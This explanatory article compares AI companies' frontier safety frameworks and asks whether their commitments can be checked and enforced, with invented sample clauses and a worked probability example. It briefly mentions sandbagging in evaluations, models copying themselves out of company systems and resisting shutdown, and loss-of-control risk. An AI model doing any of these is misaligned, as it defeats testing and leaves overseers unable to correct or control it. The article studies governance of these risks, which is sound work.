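# Comparing AI companies' safety frameworks: can their published commitments be verified and enforced?

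## What frontier safety frameworks are

A frontier safety framework, or safety framework for short, is a document in which an AI company sets out how it tests its frontier models for severe risks and what it does about the risks it finds. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Companies write these documents themselves and publish them under various names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework.

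The frameworks mainly address extreme harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most frameworks don't cover wrong answers or offensive text, although a few companies, such as Cohere and NVIDIA, include lesser harms like unlawful discrimination.

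In most frameworks, a company commits in advance to stronger protection once its models can pose a given danger, but need not guard against that danger while they are too weak to pose it. OpenAI explained its April 2025 revision in these terms, saying that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release, and that it expected this to change soon.

### One model's path to release

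Take a new OpenAI model under the April 2025 version of the framework, and follow it through a single danger, biological weapons.

Before a model exists, the company chooses its risk domains, the areas of danger it will test for. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research itself. A danger must meet five criteria to be included. There must be a plausible causal route from the model to the harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and harm on the scale just described. The outcome must also have been impossible to achieve with existing tools (OpenAI suggests those of 2021), and the damage must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI puts dangers that fall short, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, in "research categories", which it studies but does not hold to the same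 rules. Some other companies, including xAI and Naver, have a separate domain for loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot stop.

For each domain, the company then defines one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI has two per domain, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice with only a basic relevant technical background in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to the right equipment, it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human involvement.

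Companies want to know a model's counterfactual uplift, which is how much it improves a person's success at a harmful task over what they could do without it. A model that only repeats what a library already offers gives little uplift. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, and companies have chosen different ones. OpenAI compares against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind compares against a world with no generative AI. Two companies could therefore run the same test on the same model, get the same scores, and still report different amounts of uplift.

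Evaluations are the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold. For biology, they range from question sets to uplift trials, which compare novices who attempt a task with the model's help to people who lack it. Anthropic used both on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. A named evaluation is a specific test that a company identifies in advance and uses to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Companies differ in how much they rely on named evaluations. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail"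 on which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. Testers may prompt it badly or deny it useful tools, which is why frameworks cover elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. A model might also perform worse in tests than in real use, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI lists two responses to sandbagging, which are to find a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

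If the results put the model at High, the company needs safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. The safeguard standard is the level of protection these measures must reach once a model crosses a threshold. At High, OpenAI's requirements vary by domain. For biology, it requires security controls that meet its High standard and, before any release outside the company, safeguards against misuse that meet the same standard. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving when OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. For AI self-improvement, it requires only security controls.

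A release gate is a rule that a company may not deploy a model, or train it further, until a stated condition is met. At the High threshold, OpenAI bars deployment until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it also commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment if the required safeguards are not in place. Three bodies within OpenAI take part in the decision. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

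How tightly a gate binds a company depends on its wording. Discretionary language, such as "may" or "as appropriate", leaves the company free to act or not; xAI, for instance, says it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures. A marginal-risk clause lets a company judge its risk, or relax its safeguards, based on what competitors have released. OpenAI's framework has a section on marginal risk. Some readers also look for a risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies a severity, but not how likely that harm may be before the company holds a model back.

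When the company releases the model, it publishes a system card (some companies say model card), which reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders usually first learn there how the company applied its own thresholds. For example, Anthropic (2026) says in its policy's change log that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged, as it had in the system card, that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A system card is the company's own account. A compliance review adds a check, by someone outside the responsible team or outside the company, of whether the company followed its framework.

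Companies often act on doubt rather than on a clear finding that a model is dangerous. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger protections to new models because their testing could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. OpenAI acted on similar doubt at a higher threshold in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, so the rules described here may soon change.

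Other companies' frameworks follow this pattern to varying degrees. METR compared twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Anthropic, which did most to establish the pattern, has since moved away from it. Its current policy still has thresholds, but for each one it now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models and weigh it against their benefits.

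### Where the frameworks came from

Safety frameworks date from 2023. In July, leading American AI companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments that were general and set no thresholds. The same year, METR proposed company policies built around dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic adopted the first one, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

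Later that month, a summit in Seoul brought the practice of three companies closer to an industry norm. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The commitments are voluntary. As the law firm Freshfields summarised them, each company agreed to describe the thresholds at which it would deem a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Each also agreed to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

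Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit. Chinese developers later made a similarly worded domestic pledge. In both pledges, companies promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up the internal organisation needed for security (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### Who has published one

The Seoul deadline seems to have had some effect. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed eleven published frameworks in early 2025, up from three before the summit, although xAI's was still a draft. NVIDIA published its framework later that year, and METR counted twelve by December. The status of the twenty signatories in December was as follows.

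| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Had published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) |
| Had published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |

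This snapshot may be out of date for late 2026. Mistral and Z.ai are the companies to check, because both release capable models whose weights anyone can download. Neither had met the Seoul promise ten months after the deadline, and the December count does not show whether either has done so since.

A company's published commitments can be spread across several documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that OpenAI says go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents it writes to satisfy regulators. To find out what either company has promised, readers now have to consult more than one document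 and work out which governs.

### Why people compare them

For their first two years, these documents were statements of intent, and a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. Lawmakers have begun to turn them into legal obligations. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Investors and the public also rely largely on what a company has chosen to write down, because they cannot see its internal testing.

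The frameworks follow no common template, and even a shared term can mislead. OpenAI and Microsoft both use "High" for a level of danger that calls for serious safeguards. Microsoft also applies the label to nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI has set no High level for those and keeps them among its research categories. If neither company reported a High result, a reader could easily assume that both had tested for the same things.

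Vague commitments also make the frameworks harder to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the research group SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' documents. It concluded that many commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would decide, judge whether its planned response would be adequate, or determine afterwards whether it had done what it promised.

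## What makes a commitment checkable

A commitment is specific if two readers agree on what would break it, verifiable if someone outside the company can observe a breach, and enforceable if someone outside can impose a consequence, such as a fine or the loss of a contract. Vague wording can prevent outsiders from telling whether a company has kept a promise. Even when the wording is clear, they may have no way to see what the company did, or may see a clear breach and have no power to respond.

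The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to good practice for AI companies, recommends thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. Outsiders rarely have the same information as the company, so they may be unable to verify a commitment that meets this standard.

A few invented examples show that a commitment can have one of these properties and lack another. If a company promises to keep its model's weights on no more than five servers, everyone can agree on what would break the promise, but nobody outside the company can count the servers. If it promises a "thorough" system card with every release, anyone would notice a missing card, but readers could disagree about whether ten pages is thorough. If a contract lets a government customer cancel when the company's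 safeguards are not "appropriate", the customer has power over the company, even though the word is vague and the customer cannot see the safeguards.

A commitment can also be specific and verifiable without being enforceable. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was fairly specific, and anyone could verify it by looking for the document, but nobody had the power to penalise Mistral and Zhipu when they missed the deadline.

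A commitment can have all three properties and still be inadequate, because checking it shows only whether the company kept it. For example, a company could sign a contract to give each new model a ten-question chemistry quiz, publish the score, and pay a fine if it failed to do so. Outsiders could easily check and enforce that commitment, but it would protect almost nobody. Conversely, a company with vague commitments may have excellent safeguards.

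### The parts of a checkable commitment

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out the original idea, lists five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. To check a single commitment, it is more useful to divide it into eight parts, because a company can escape the commitment through a gap in any one of them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are still behind the leaders, provides model wording for most of these parts. METR cautions that the template's stricter measures may not be enough for companies at the frontier.

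The trigger is the condition that puts a commitment into effect. Companies can tie it to a capability (something the model can do) or to an outcome (whether a malicious person with the model could carry out a defined threat scenario). *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers both types. A precise trigger lets an outsider compare a published result with the threshold, and keeps the company from deciding where the threshold was after seeing the result. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, Titus (2024) criticised OpenAI's first framework for imprecise phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", noting that because safeguards cost money, a company has an incentive to read such phrases in its own favour.

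However, precise triggers are hard to write. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, identified six measurement problems in putting safety frameworks into practice. METR's template supplies exact wording for many things but leaves the threshold for chemical and biological weapons blank for the company to fill in.

If a commitment names an evaluation and sets a threshold in advance, outsiders can check whether the company ran that test and how the model scored. Otherwise, the company can run several tests and rely on the most reassuring result. METR's template requires an early-stage model to score below a set threshold on tests such as ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols on which human experts score 79%.

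The commitment should also set a minimum for elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability. Under the template, a company can claim that a task is beyond its model only after making the kind of effort that a malicious actor with the model's weights and code might make. That could include fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks and giving it any tools that would help. Companies should treat the tests named in a commitment as a minimum. The UK government warned that predefined tests were unlikely to detect every risk reliably, and advised companies to also consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings.

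A checkable commitment states when the company must test and act. METR's template requires a full evaluation of any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) of the last model evaluated. It also requires one every six months, because developers can make an existing model more capable without retraining it from scratch. An outsider can compare such dates with the release date. If a commitment has no dates, a company can test after launch, or keep a worrying result "under review" for a year, without breaking it.

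The consequence is what the company must do once a model crosses the threshold. If a commitment names no consequence, the company can announce that a model has crossed the threshold and carry on as before. Under the template, a company that cannot confirm that its security is strong enough within four weeks of starting an evaluation must halt frontier development. It is harder for outsiders to see whether training has stopped than whether a product is on sale. The UK government also recommended that companies prepare for a pause, for instance by warning customers that they might lose access. Outsiders can look for those preparations, such as a term in customer contracts, long before a pause is needed.

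Someone also has to set the thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which drew 166 responses from experts in 2024, found general agreement that several kinds of stakeholder should have a say in setting thresholds. METR's template gives an internal committee and an outside organisation the final word on whether a model has crossed one. If a commitment names the decision-maker, investigators know whom to question and anyone can look for a conflict of interest. Otherwise, each person involved can say that someone else made the decision.

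Disclosure does the most to make a specific promise verifiable. METR's template has the company publish its capability report within two weeks of the date when it has both approved the report and released the model commercially. A company that used a dangerous model only internally would therefore never have to publish the report. Earlier disclosure would narrow this gap. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists facts that companies could share publicly or with trusted partners before training starts, including whether they expect the model to approach a risk threshold. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details from the public, since malicious actors could exploit a full account of the tests and safeguards, but they can give those details to an auditor. If a company discloses nothing to anyone, only its own staff can notice a breach,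 so the template gives them an anonymous way to report one.

Exceptions are the circumstances in which the company may set the promise aside. In 2023 METR accepted that a careful developer might sometimes continue despite the danger, if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other way to prevent that risk. But METR wanted the developer to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its work was no longer safe. They could then judge whether the circumstances justified the exception. Without that notice, they couldn't tell an exception from an ordinary breach. Titus raised a related concern about an emergency clause in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself would judge whether a rival was that reckless.

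The last part is the rule for revision. If a company can rewrite its framework at will, it can change a commitment instead of breaking it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the day Anthropic released version 3.0, a member of its staff pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, although readers could easily get the impression that the policy was binding. Under METR's template, a committee approves changes at least two weeks before they take effect, and the company keeps a changelog and links to old versions. Outsiders can then work out which rules applied on the day of a decision, but they may get no advance warning of a change because the company only has to publish it on adoption.

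### A vague promise, rewritten

An invented promise might read, "We will not deploy a model that gives meaningful uplift without adequate safeguards." It has a trigger and a consequence, but careful readers could disagree about both. The rewritten version below is also invented, and its numbers are illustrations rather than recommendations.

"Meaningful uplift" can be measured in more than one way. If 2% of novices complete a difficult biology task without the model and 6% complete it with the model's help, the model has tripled their success rate but added only four percentage points. The company has to choose a measure, and here it chooses percentage points, with the threshold at 15.

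The company must also decide how to treat uncertain results. Suppose a trial has 100 novices in each group, and 10% succeed without the model and 16% with it. The observed difference is 6 points, well below the 15-point threshold. But with so few people, chance could have hidden a larger effect, and the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from about −3 to just over 15 points. The model stays below the threshold if the rule uses the observed difference, but crosses it if the rule uses the top of the interval. Under the second rule, uncertainty counts against the company, which can reduce it by testing more people. With 400 novices in each group and the same success rates, the top of the interval would fall to about 11 points.

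The full clause, with "the Assessor" standing for an outside laboratory that the company names, might read as follows.

| Part | Rewritten wording (invented) |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model crosses the threshold if the top of the 95% confidence interval for its uplift in Trial B is 15 percentage points or more. |
| Named evaluation and effort | In Trial B, at least 100 novices with the model and the internet, and at least 100 with the internet but no AI model, attempt the same harmless stand-in for a step in making a biological weapon. The Assessor uses a version of the model without refusal training, after at least 300 hours of work to bring out its full ability. |
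| Timing | The Assessor finishes Trial B no more than 60 days before release, and repeats it every six months while the model is on sale. |
| Consequence | We will not release a model that crosses the threshold until outside experts have spent 500 hours attacking its safeguards and obtained usable answers to no more than 2 of 50 prohibited questions. If a model already on sale crosses the threshold and has not passed this test, we will withdraw it within seven days. |
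| Who decides | The Assessor alone decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards have passed. |
| Disclosure | By the day of release, we will publish the dates and results of both tests and the Assessor's decision, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. |
| Exceptions | We may give up to 50 vetted researchers earlier access, if we announce it within three days. We will make no other exceptions. |
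| Revision | Changes take effect 30 days after we publish them, and do not apply to a model whose testing has begun. |

Outsiders could now find the company in breach. Suppose it puts a model on general sale on 3 March, and its report shows that Trial B ended on 20 December. The gap is 73 days, so anyone can show from two public dates that the company has broken the clause. Other breaches would be harder to see. For example, outsiders would have to trust the Assessor that testers spent 300 hours on the model.

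The new wording does not make the promise enforceable, because only a contract or a law could give someone outside the company the power to impose a penalty. It also does not show that the promise is adequate. The stand-in task may be a poor guide to real weapons work, and a model that stayed just below the threshold could go on sale without safeguards.

### Proposed criteria for whole frameworks

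Three works published in 2024 and 2025 proposed criteria for judging or improving whole frameworks, and each covers a different selection of these parts. Titus wrote when Anthropic and OpenAI had only just published their first versions, and set out nine criteria:

1. The framework covers the full range of potential catastrophic risks.
2. It states the company's acceptable level of risk, in terms of likelihood and severity.
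3. It defines capability levels and risk thresholds clearly, with numbers where possible.
4. It describes evaluation procedures in detail.
5. It commits the company to particular safeguards at each threshold.
6. Those safeguards would be effective.
7. Governance structures ensure that the company fulfils its commitments.
8. There is a mechanism for regular updates.
9. The company publishes most results and methods for models above the lowest level of risk.

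Titus illustrated the sixth criterion, adequacy, with OpenAI's first framework, in which a model could reach the Critical level by being able to copy itself out of the company's systems. Titus argued that other safeguards would be useless by that point, so a company should not train or keep a model that comes close to the threshold. The remaining criteria cover most parts of a checkable commitment, but none requires the company to test by a certain date. Titus called the list aspirational and said that no existing framework met even most of it. Titus also acknowledged that too much precision might lead companies to follow checklists that soon become obsolete instead of using their judgement.

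*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) turns criteria of this kind into a grading tool. The rubric has seven criteria in three groups. Two concern effectiveness, namely credibility (whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it) and robustness (whether it allows for uncertainty). Three concern adherence, covering how feasible the commitments are, how likely the company is to comply, and whether the responsible staff have enough resources and independence. The last two, transparency and external scrutiny, concern assurance to outsiders. The rubric divides the seven criteria into 21 more concrete indicators. One indicator of transparency is whether the framework is described completely enough for a third party to carry it out independently.

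Graders give each criterion a mark from A to F. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal, and an F that almost every part needs work. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to arrive at the marks:

- In a survey, independent experts (preferably more than 20) grade the framework separately. This is relatively cheap.
- In a Delphi study, experts grade it, read each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them at a workshop, and may then change their marks. This takes longer, and participants may defer to prominent colleagues.
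- In an audit, reviewers see confidential material, interview staff and may watch safety tests. This works only if the company cooperates.

"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" describes audits as especially useful for judging credibility and the three adherence criteria, which depend on facts the public cannot see. Outsiders who are surveyed can therefore judge how clear a promise is much better than how likely the company is to keep it.

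The rubric contains no sample commitments, so a company with a D for transparency would learn what to improve but not how. Many of the criteria are also matters of judgement, and two graders may give different marks. Nor does the rubric weight its criteria, although Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that top marks elsewhere would not make up for an F on both credibility and robustness. For graders who want one overall score, they suggest multiplying the three groups:

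(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Multiplying the group scores penalizes a framework that does very badly in one group. But the weights don't affect the ranking, because their product scales every company's score by the same factor. Graders who wanted one group to count for more would have to use the weights as exponents. SaferAI later graded frameworks in more detail, using the 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

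In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research grouped earlier criticisms into demands that frameworks be more specific, broader and easier to verify. Pistillo proposed replacing current frameworks with "FSPs Plus", which has two main elements.

One approach is to base triggers on precursory capabilities, smaller abilities without which a model could not have the dangerous one. For example, a model that cannot keep track of a long laboratory procedure presumably cannot guide a novice through making a weapon. Standards bodies would agree on a list of these abilities for all companies to use, so that a trigger would mean the same thing everywhere. A company can rule out the danger if a model lacks one of the necessary abilities, but a model that has it may still be harmless. These triggers therefore give early warning but cause more false alarms, which METR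 had already worried about in 2023.

Pistillo also considers whether such a list is feasible. Researchers understand AI capabilities poorly, the capabilities change fast, and an international standard usually takes about three years. It might be easier to agree on a better definition of "meaningfully improved assistance". Pistillo proposes starting with what experts already agree on, through the Frontier Model Forum, and letting standards bodies refine the list later. That would save time, but the first list would leave gaps wherever experts disagree, and the companies would be writing their own triggers.

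The other element is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. A company would make one at set points, such as before further development, internal use and public release, and ideally would not proceed until the argument succeeded. If the argument exposed a weakness in the safeguards, the company would strengthen its framework. Pistillo cites an estimate that companies have less than a 20% chance of producing safety cases that give high assurance, and would probably not pause if they failed. Pistillo therefore suggests phasing in the duty to act on safety cases, and argues that even imperfect ones would make a company's reasoning easier to follow. The paper's sample clause applies when a system is "plausibly capable" of a precursory capability and the company cannot demonstrate that the system is safe,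 but it would still need to say who judges each point.

| Part | Titus | Alaga and colleagues | Pistillo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Clear thresholds, with numbers where possible | Precise wording | Standard list of precursory capabilities |
| Named evaluation and effort | Detailed test procedures | Pass and fail criteria, but no rule on effort | Tests for the standard list, but no rule on effort |
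| Timing | No test dates | Safety margins, but no test dates | Safety cases at set points |
| Consequence | Particular safeguards at each threshold | Only whether the planned measures would work | No further scaling or release without a successful safety case |
| Who decides | Governance structures | Clear ownership, separate oversight, independent staff | Standards bodies define triggers, but nobody is named to judge safety cases |
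| Disclosure | Most results and methods | Complete commitments with reasons, expert reviews and audits | Readable safety arguments, but no duty to publish them |
| Exceptions | A criticism of Anthropic's emergency clause, but no rule | Not covered | Not covered |
| Revision | Regular updates | Continual review | Updates that follow from safety cases |

Exceptions are the weakest point in all three. A company could do well on every other row and still reserve the right to set its promises aside without telling anyone. METR's 2023 proposal would prevent that secrecy by requiring a company to openly declare when it invokes an exception.

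## How much assurance a vague commitment gives

An outsider learns something from a company's promise only if some action would break it. If a company promises not to release a model before June, releasing it in May would break the promise. But a company that writes that it "may delay release as appropriate" can release the model tomorrow, in June or never without breaking its word, so the statement should barely change what an outsider expects the company to do.

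### A worked example

How much a promise should change someone's expectations depends on which companies would make it. In an example with invented numbers, 50 of 100 companies are careful, meaning they would hold back a dangerous model, and the other 50 are careless. An outsider who knows nothing else about one of these companies should put the chance that it is careful at 50%.

Suppose that 90% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones publish a vague promise, because doing so carries almost no risk. A checkable promise is riskier for a careless company, because outsiders could catch the company breaking it. Suppose that 90% of careful companies still make one, but only 30% of careless ones do.

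| Promise | Careful companies that make it | Careless companies that make it | Chance that a company making it is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 45 in 90, or 50% |
| Checkable | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 45 in 60, or 75% |

The vague promise leaves the outsider's estimate that the company is careful at 50%, and the checkable one raises it to 75%. These figures come from Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. The outsider multiplies the starting odds, here 1 to 1, by the share of careful companies that would make the promise divided by the share of careless ones that would. That ratio is 1 for the vague promise, so the odds stay the same, and 3 for the checkable promise, so they become 3 to 1.

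The outsider should also lower the estimate for a company that declines to make the checkable promise. Of the 40 companies that decline, 5 are careful and 35 are careless, so the chance that such a company is careful is 12.5%.

These figures assume that careless companies fear getting caught. If nobody checked, perhaps 80% of them would make the precise promise as well, and the estimate would rise only to 53%. A checkable promise can also change what companies do. If 5 of the 15 careless companies that made the promise kept it to avoid embarrassment, 50 of the 60 (83%) would hold back a dangerous model.

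Real clauses are rarely as empty as "may delay release as appropriate". OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" rule, for example, prevents it from releasing a High model with no safeguards at all. But even a careless company would probably add some safeguards, if only to avoid bad publicity, so the clause does little to distinguish careless companies from careful ones. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the safeguards that OpenAI lists against misuse "fine directions", but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

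### What OpenAI's framework permits

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this argument on a real document. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, they examined what the wording of the framework's April 2025 version means for OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee), the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

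The method comes from affordance theory, which studies how objects make some actions easy and others hard. For instance, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents it. The method uses six verbs to classify what a document does.

| Verb | Meaning | What Coggins and colleagues put there |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Requires an action, with no way round it | Nothing |
| Request | Asks for an action that people can avoid | Testing for the tracked dangers; board oversight of leadership's decisions |
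| Encourage | Favours an action | Deploying models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities |
| Discourage | Disfavours an action | Recommending extra safeguards for those models |
| Allow | Leaves an action open | Leadership rejecting the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations |
| Refuse | Rules out an action, with no way round it | The Safety Advisory Group blocking a decision by leadership |

The analysis is most persuasive about who makes the decisions. Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members, controls the resources for the work, and can make decisions without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership could therefore release a model over the group's objections without breaking any rule about how it makes decisions. The release gate would still apply, but leadership also judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so an outsider who disagreed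 would struggle to show a breach.

The paper's main claim, that the framework demands nothing, is weaker evidence of vagueness. The framework contains some firm language, such as OpenAI's commitment to pause at the Critical level. Coggins and colleagues still classify the testing as only requested, partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". Every voluntary policy would fail that test, however precise its wording. The paper also applies this reasoning inconsistently, since it puts the ban on filibusters under "refuse", though a PDF file can't refuse anything either. The claim is better read as a finding that the framework's text alone doesn't enable anyone outside OpenAI to enforce it.

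The word "encourage" also seems too strong for models with Medium capabilities. OpenAI had dropped its "low" and "medium" labels because they played no operational part in its work, and Coggins and colleagues took this as encouragement to deploy such models. But the 2023 version already allowed OpenAI to deploy models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and only those. That rule was easier to check than "sufficiently minimize" because an outsider could compare a published score with it, although OpenAI awarded the score itself.

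Coggins and colleagues also compared the framework with MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories, and found that OpenAI asks for evaluations in only three of them. This comparison measures the framework's scope but is little evidence of how much assurance it gives, because a company could cover a few dangers precisely or many vaguely. They also note that OpenAI tests for problems such as bias and hallucination outside the framework.

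The paper's statement that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the Safety and Security Committee was out of date. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee became independent in September 2024 under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and has authority to delay a release. TIME reported that Altman left the committee. In late 2025, according to Fortune (2025), regulators in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure.

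The chief executive therefore faces a more independent check than the paper suggests. Under the framework, the board "may" reverse leadership's decisions. Here "may" gives the board a power instead of excusing the company from a duty, but it does not require the board to use that power.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. The paper covers only OpenAI's framework, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's wording is looser than its rivals'. It also does not report whether a second, independent team would have sorted the clauses the same way.

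### The case for flexibility

Companies have good reasons to want room for judgment, one of which is that the science is unsettled. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures. AI developers have no comparable record, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains. A company that published an exact figure today might therefore be claiming knowledge that nobody has. Even in biology, where companies largely agree on what to watch for, the Forum found that their thresholds all rely on a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material" to describe uplift. It also concluded that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold.

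A company that cannot define "significant" help with a number can still commit to a process for judging it. For example, it could promise that three biologists, named in advance, will each judge whether a new model gives novices significant help. It would publish their opinions before release and apply its High safeguards if at least two said yes. "Significant" would still be undefined, but anyone could check whether the company had published the opinions and, if at least two said yes, whether it claimed to have applied the safeguards. The company might choose biologists who tend to agree with it, but their names would be public.

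Other parts of the process don't need a number either, such as record keeping and triggers for reassessing the framework, both of which METR (2025) includes in its outline of a safety framework. Uncertainty also cannot explain all of the vague wording. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an assessment for SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that some companies already make firmer commitments than their peers.

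A precise threshold can also be wrong. Limits on the computing power used in training are easy to understand and measure, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that better algorithms may let developers build dangerous models with less computing power than expected. A fixed limit could then miss a dangerous small model while catching harmless large ones. Needlessly restricting a model can also hold back useful research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that the biological skills that could help someone make a weapon are closely related to those that speed up drug discovery.

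Precise commitments can also narrow a company's attention. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets certain criteria, one of which is that it can be measured. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, worried that OpenAI's approach would delay action on dangers that were not yet serious until it was too late. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, found that most frameworks handle well-understood threats better than those that developers don't yet understand. A broad promise to deal with "emerging risks" can at least cover dangers that nobody expected.

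A company can guard against both problems by using its judgement only to add protection. A model that crossed the published threshold would always need the stronger safeguards, and the company could also apply them to a model that worried it for some other reason. This would let the company compensate for a threshold that turned out to be too high. If the threshold was too low, the company would have to apply stronger safeguards than necessary until it announced a revision, and outsiders could read its reasons for the change.

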